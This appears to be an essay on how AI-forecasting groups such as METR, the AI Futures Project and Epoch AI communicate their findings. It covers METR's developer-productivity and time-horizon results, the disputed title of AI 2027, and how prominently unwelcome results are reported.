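METR considered these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken.

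Missing tasks can make AI's benefit look smaller than it is. In an invented example, a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest, so it cuts the total time by 20%. If the developer keeps half of those 40 out of the trial, the measured reduction is 12.5%, and if the developer keeps out all 40, it is zero. For this reason, METR thought its estimates probably understated the benefit, but it called the data only very weak evidence of how large the benefit was.

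People misread this update too. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, responded to posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, when METR had said that it couldn't get a reliable result. METR may have added to the confusion by writing of a "speedup of -18%". The minus sign means less time, but a newcomer could easily read a negative speedup as a slowdown. Also, 18% less time would mean about 22% more work per hour (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22), not 18%.

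METR released the data, so readers who distrusted its summary could write their own. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup over the whole sample and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR is considering several new designs. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or give everyone fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. This would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it might deter even more of the people who dislike working without AI.

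### The time-horizon chart

Before wording the trial's chart, METR reviewed the reaction to its time-horizon paper. Many people had read the trend as a claim about all tasks, but METR was comfortable making that claim only about software tasks that a computer can score. METR had discussed the limits at length in the paper, but wished it had stated them more clearly in places such as the blog post.

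In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors listed further misunderstandings for METR. A four-hour time horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for four hours, since models usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that someone can safely hand over any four-hour task, because the model succeeds only half the time at that length, and some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. If a project needed five such tasks, and their outcomes were independent, the model would complete all five about 3% of the time.

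The author didn't know whether Claude Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but stood by the long-run trend, in which horizons double every six to seven months. Extending that trend gives a one-month horizon in 2030. Comparing two new models by their exact horizons therefore uses the least reliable part of the chart.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thought caveats weren't enough. In December 2025, METR's summary still began by describing "the length of tasks AI agents can complete" and mentioned software only in the forecast. METR had regretted the blog post's lack of clarity four months earlier, so it could reasonably have put "software" in the first sentence by December.

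Witkin also argued that METR should have led with a different graph, which showed that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, the ones most like real work. That would have discouraged some of the boldest readings but caused other misreadings. Even the messier tasks were fairly tidy compared with real jobs, and a success rate at one point in time doesn't show how fast models are improving, which was the paper's main subject.

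His objection to the phrase "tasks that take humans" is stronger. METR timed people it had recruited mostly through its own network and paid by the hour, plus bonuses. These people didn't know the codebases. On a few issues from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than they were. "Tasks that take a skilled newcomer an hour" would have been more accurate and hardly longer.

METR usually defends the trend by arguing that it holds even if the individual times are wrong. If every time were ten times too long, the forecast dates would move by about 23 months (log₂ 10, or 3.3 doublings, at seven months each). Witkin replied that the errors may vary with task length. For example, if a measured rise from one minute to four hours had really been a rise to only 48 minutes, there would be 5.6 doublings instead of 7.9, and the doubling time would be ten months instead of seven.

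The error could also go the other way. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR found that people often spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this inflated the recorded times for short tasks more than for long ones, models improved faster than the chart shows. METR had not commented when Witkin's article came out.

### The title of *AI 2027*

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, none of the authors had a median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across almost all intellectual work) as early as 2027. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives two authors' medians over time.

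| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The authors say in their defense that 2027 was roughly their modal year, the single most likely one. The mode can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster puts a 12% chance on AGI arriving before 2027, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, and 10% on 2029, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the forecaster gives a 68% chance that AGI arrives after 2027.

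In *50*, an AXRP episode on the scenario, Filan (2026) asked Lifland how readers should interpret it. Lifland said the team had aimed for the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail. He also described a problem with choosing the most likely event at each step. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the writer will leave it out every month, even though it has a 52% chance of happening within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). Unexpected delays get left out for the same reason, so events in the story will tend to happen earlier than in its authors' median forecasts.

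Another, more practical reason was that the year had been Kokotajlo's median when the project started, and changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting. At launch, Scott Alexander subtitled Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", admitted that the date would be "annoying to change", and suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

Critics still thought the title misleading. One forum user called it very odd and said that, by the authors' own forecasts, events would seem to disprove the warning just before people needed it. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an early review, noted that almost nobody associated with the scenario seemed to expect things to move that fast.

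Lifland replied that a modal year was a reasonable choice if the authors were open about it, and that each of them saw at least a 20% chance of superhuman AI coders by 2027. But he conceded that perhaps they should have set the story later. Kokotajlo said that a footnote on the front page had explained their longer medians. He later thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title, though one reader objected that the scenario contains very little about superintelligence.

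Warning people about a date that is less likely than not can be sensible, since a 20% chance of something that dangerous would justify preparing for it. But the foreword to *AI 2027* gives the goal as "predictive accuracy", so readers had good reason to take the year as a forecast. They were also much more likely to remember the title than the footnote. The month after publication, *The New York Times* ran an interview with Kokotajlo under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination" (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

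In November 2025, the authors added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later. Two months later, they had to correct several newspapers, including *The Washington Post*, which had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. If each year stands for its midpoint, as in the project's graph, his median had moved about two and a half years, from mid-2028 to December 2030. Measuring from the 2027 mode instead makes the change look a year longer. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't reported the old medians "very prominently". A subtitle like Alexander's on the scenario's own site might have prevented some of this confusion.

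### Prominence for unwelcome results

In 2025 METR put its measured result in the title, "AI Slows Down Developers", despite doubts about how far it applied. This is good evidence that METR will give prominence to a result its researchers didn't expect. In its 2026 follow-up, METR wrote that late-2025 AI "likely accelerated" developers, although the confidence intervals for both groups included no effect. It had reasons to expect that the measurements underestimated the speedup, and it mentioned the selection problem in the same sentence. But this time it gave its own interpretation rather than the measured result, and that interpretation also fit its researchers' expectations.

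METR has been more cautious elsewhere. In July 2026, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He said at the top that this was his own opinion, that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the math but no second person had. The warning was needed because the estimate started from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged and assumed that the code's quality and verbosity hadn't changed. Becker and colleagues had avoided that kind of measure because AI can produce longer code that does the same thing.

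The AI Futures Project also publishes results that count against its scenario. In February 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) reports in the opening paragraph that the new model predicts full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one did. However, the subtitle announced only a "significantly improved" model, so someone who read just the title and subtitle would not have learned that the forecast had moved later.

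Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with what happened. Epoch worked on it with the AI Futures Project and the forecasting site AI Digest. Because people made their forecasts before anyone knew the results, the organizations couldn't choose questions that favored one side. Epoch's staff disagree about AI risk, so it's hard to say which results would be unwelcome there. In its early edits, Epoch avoided drawing attention to certain topics because of the possible consequences, not to match an expected result.

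AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy don't appear to have published a rule for wording results that are likely to be misread. AI Impacts gave its latest survey a neutral title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but this leaves journalists to choose the headline number. Cotra tried to prevent misreading by asking people not to share her key graphics in isolation, but she had to rely on them to comply.
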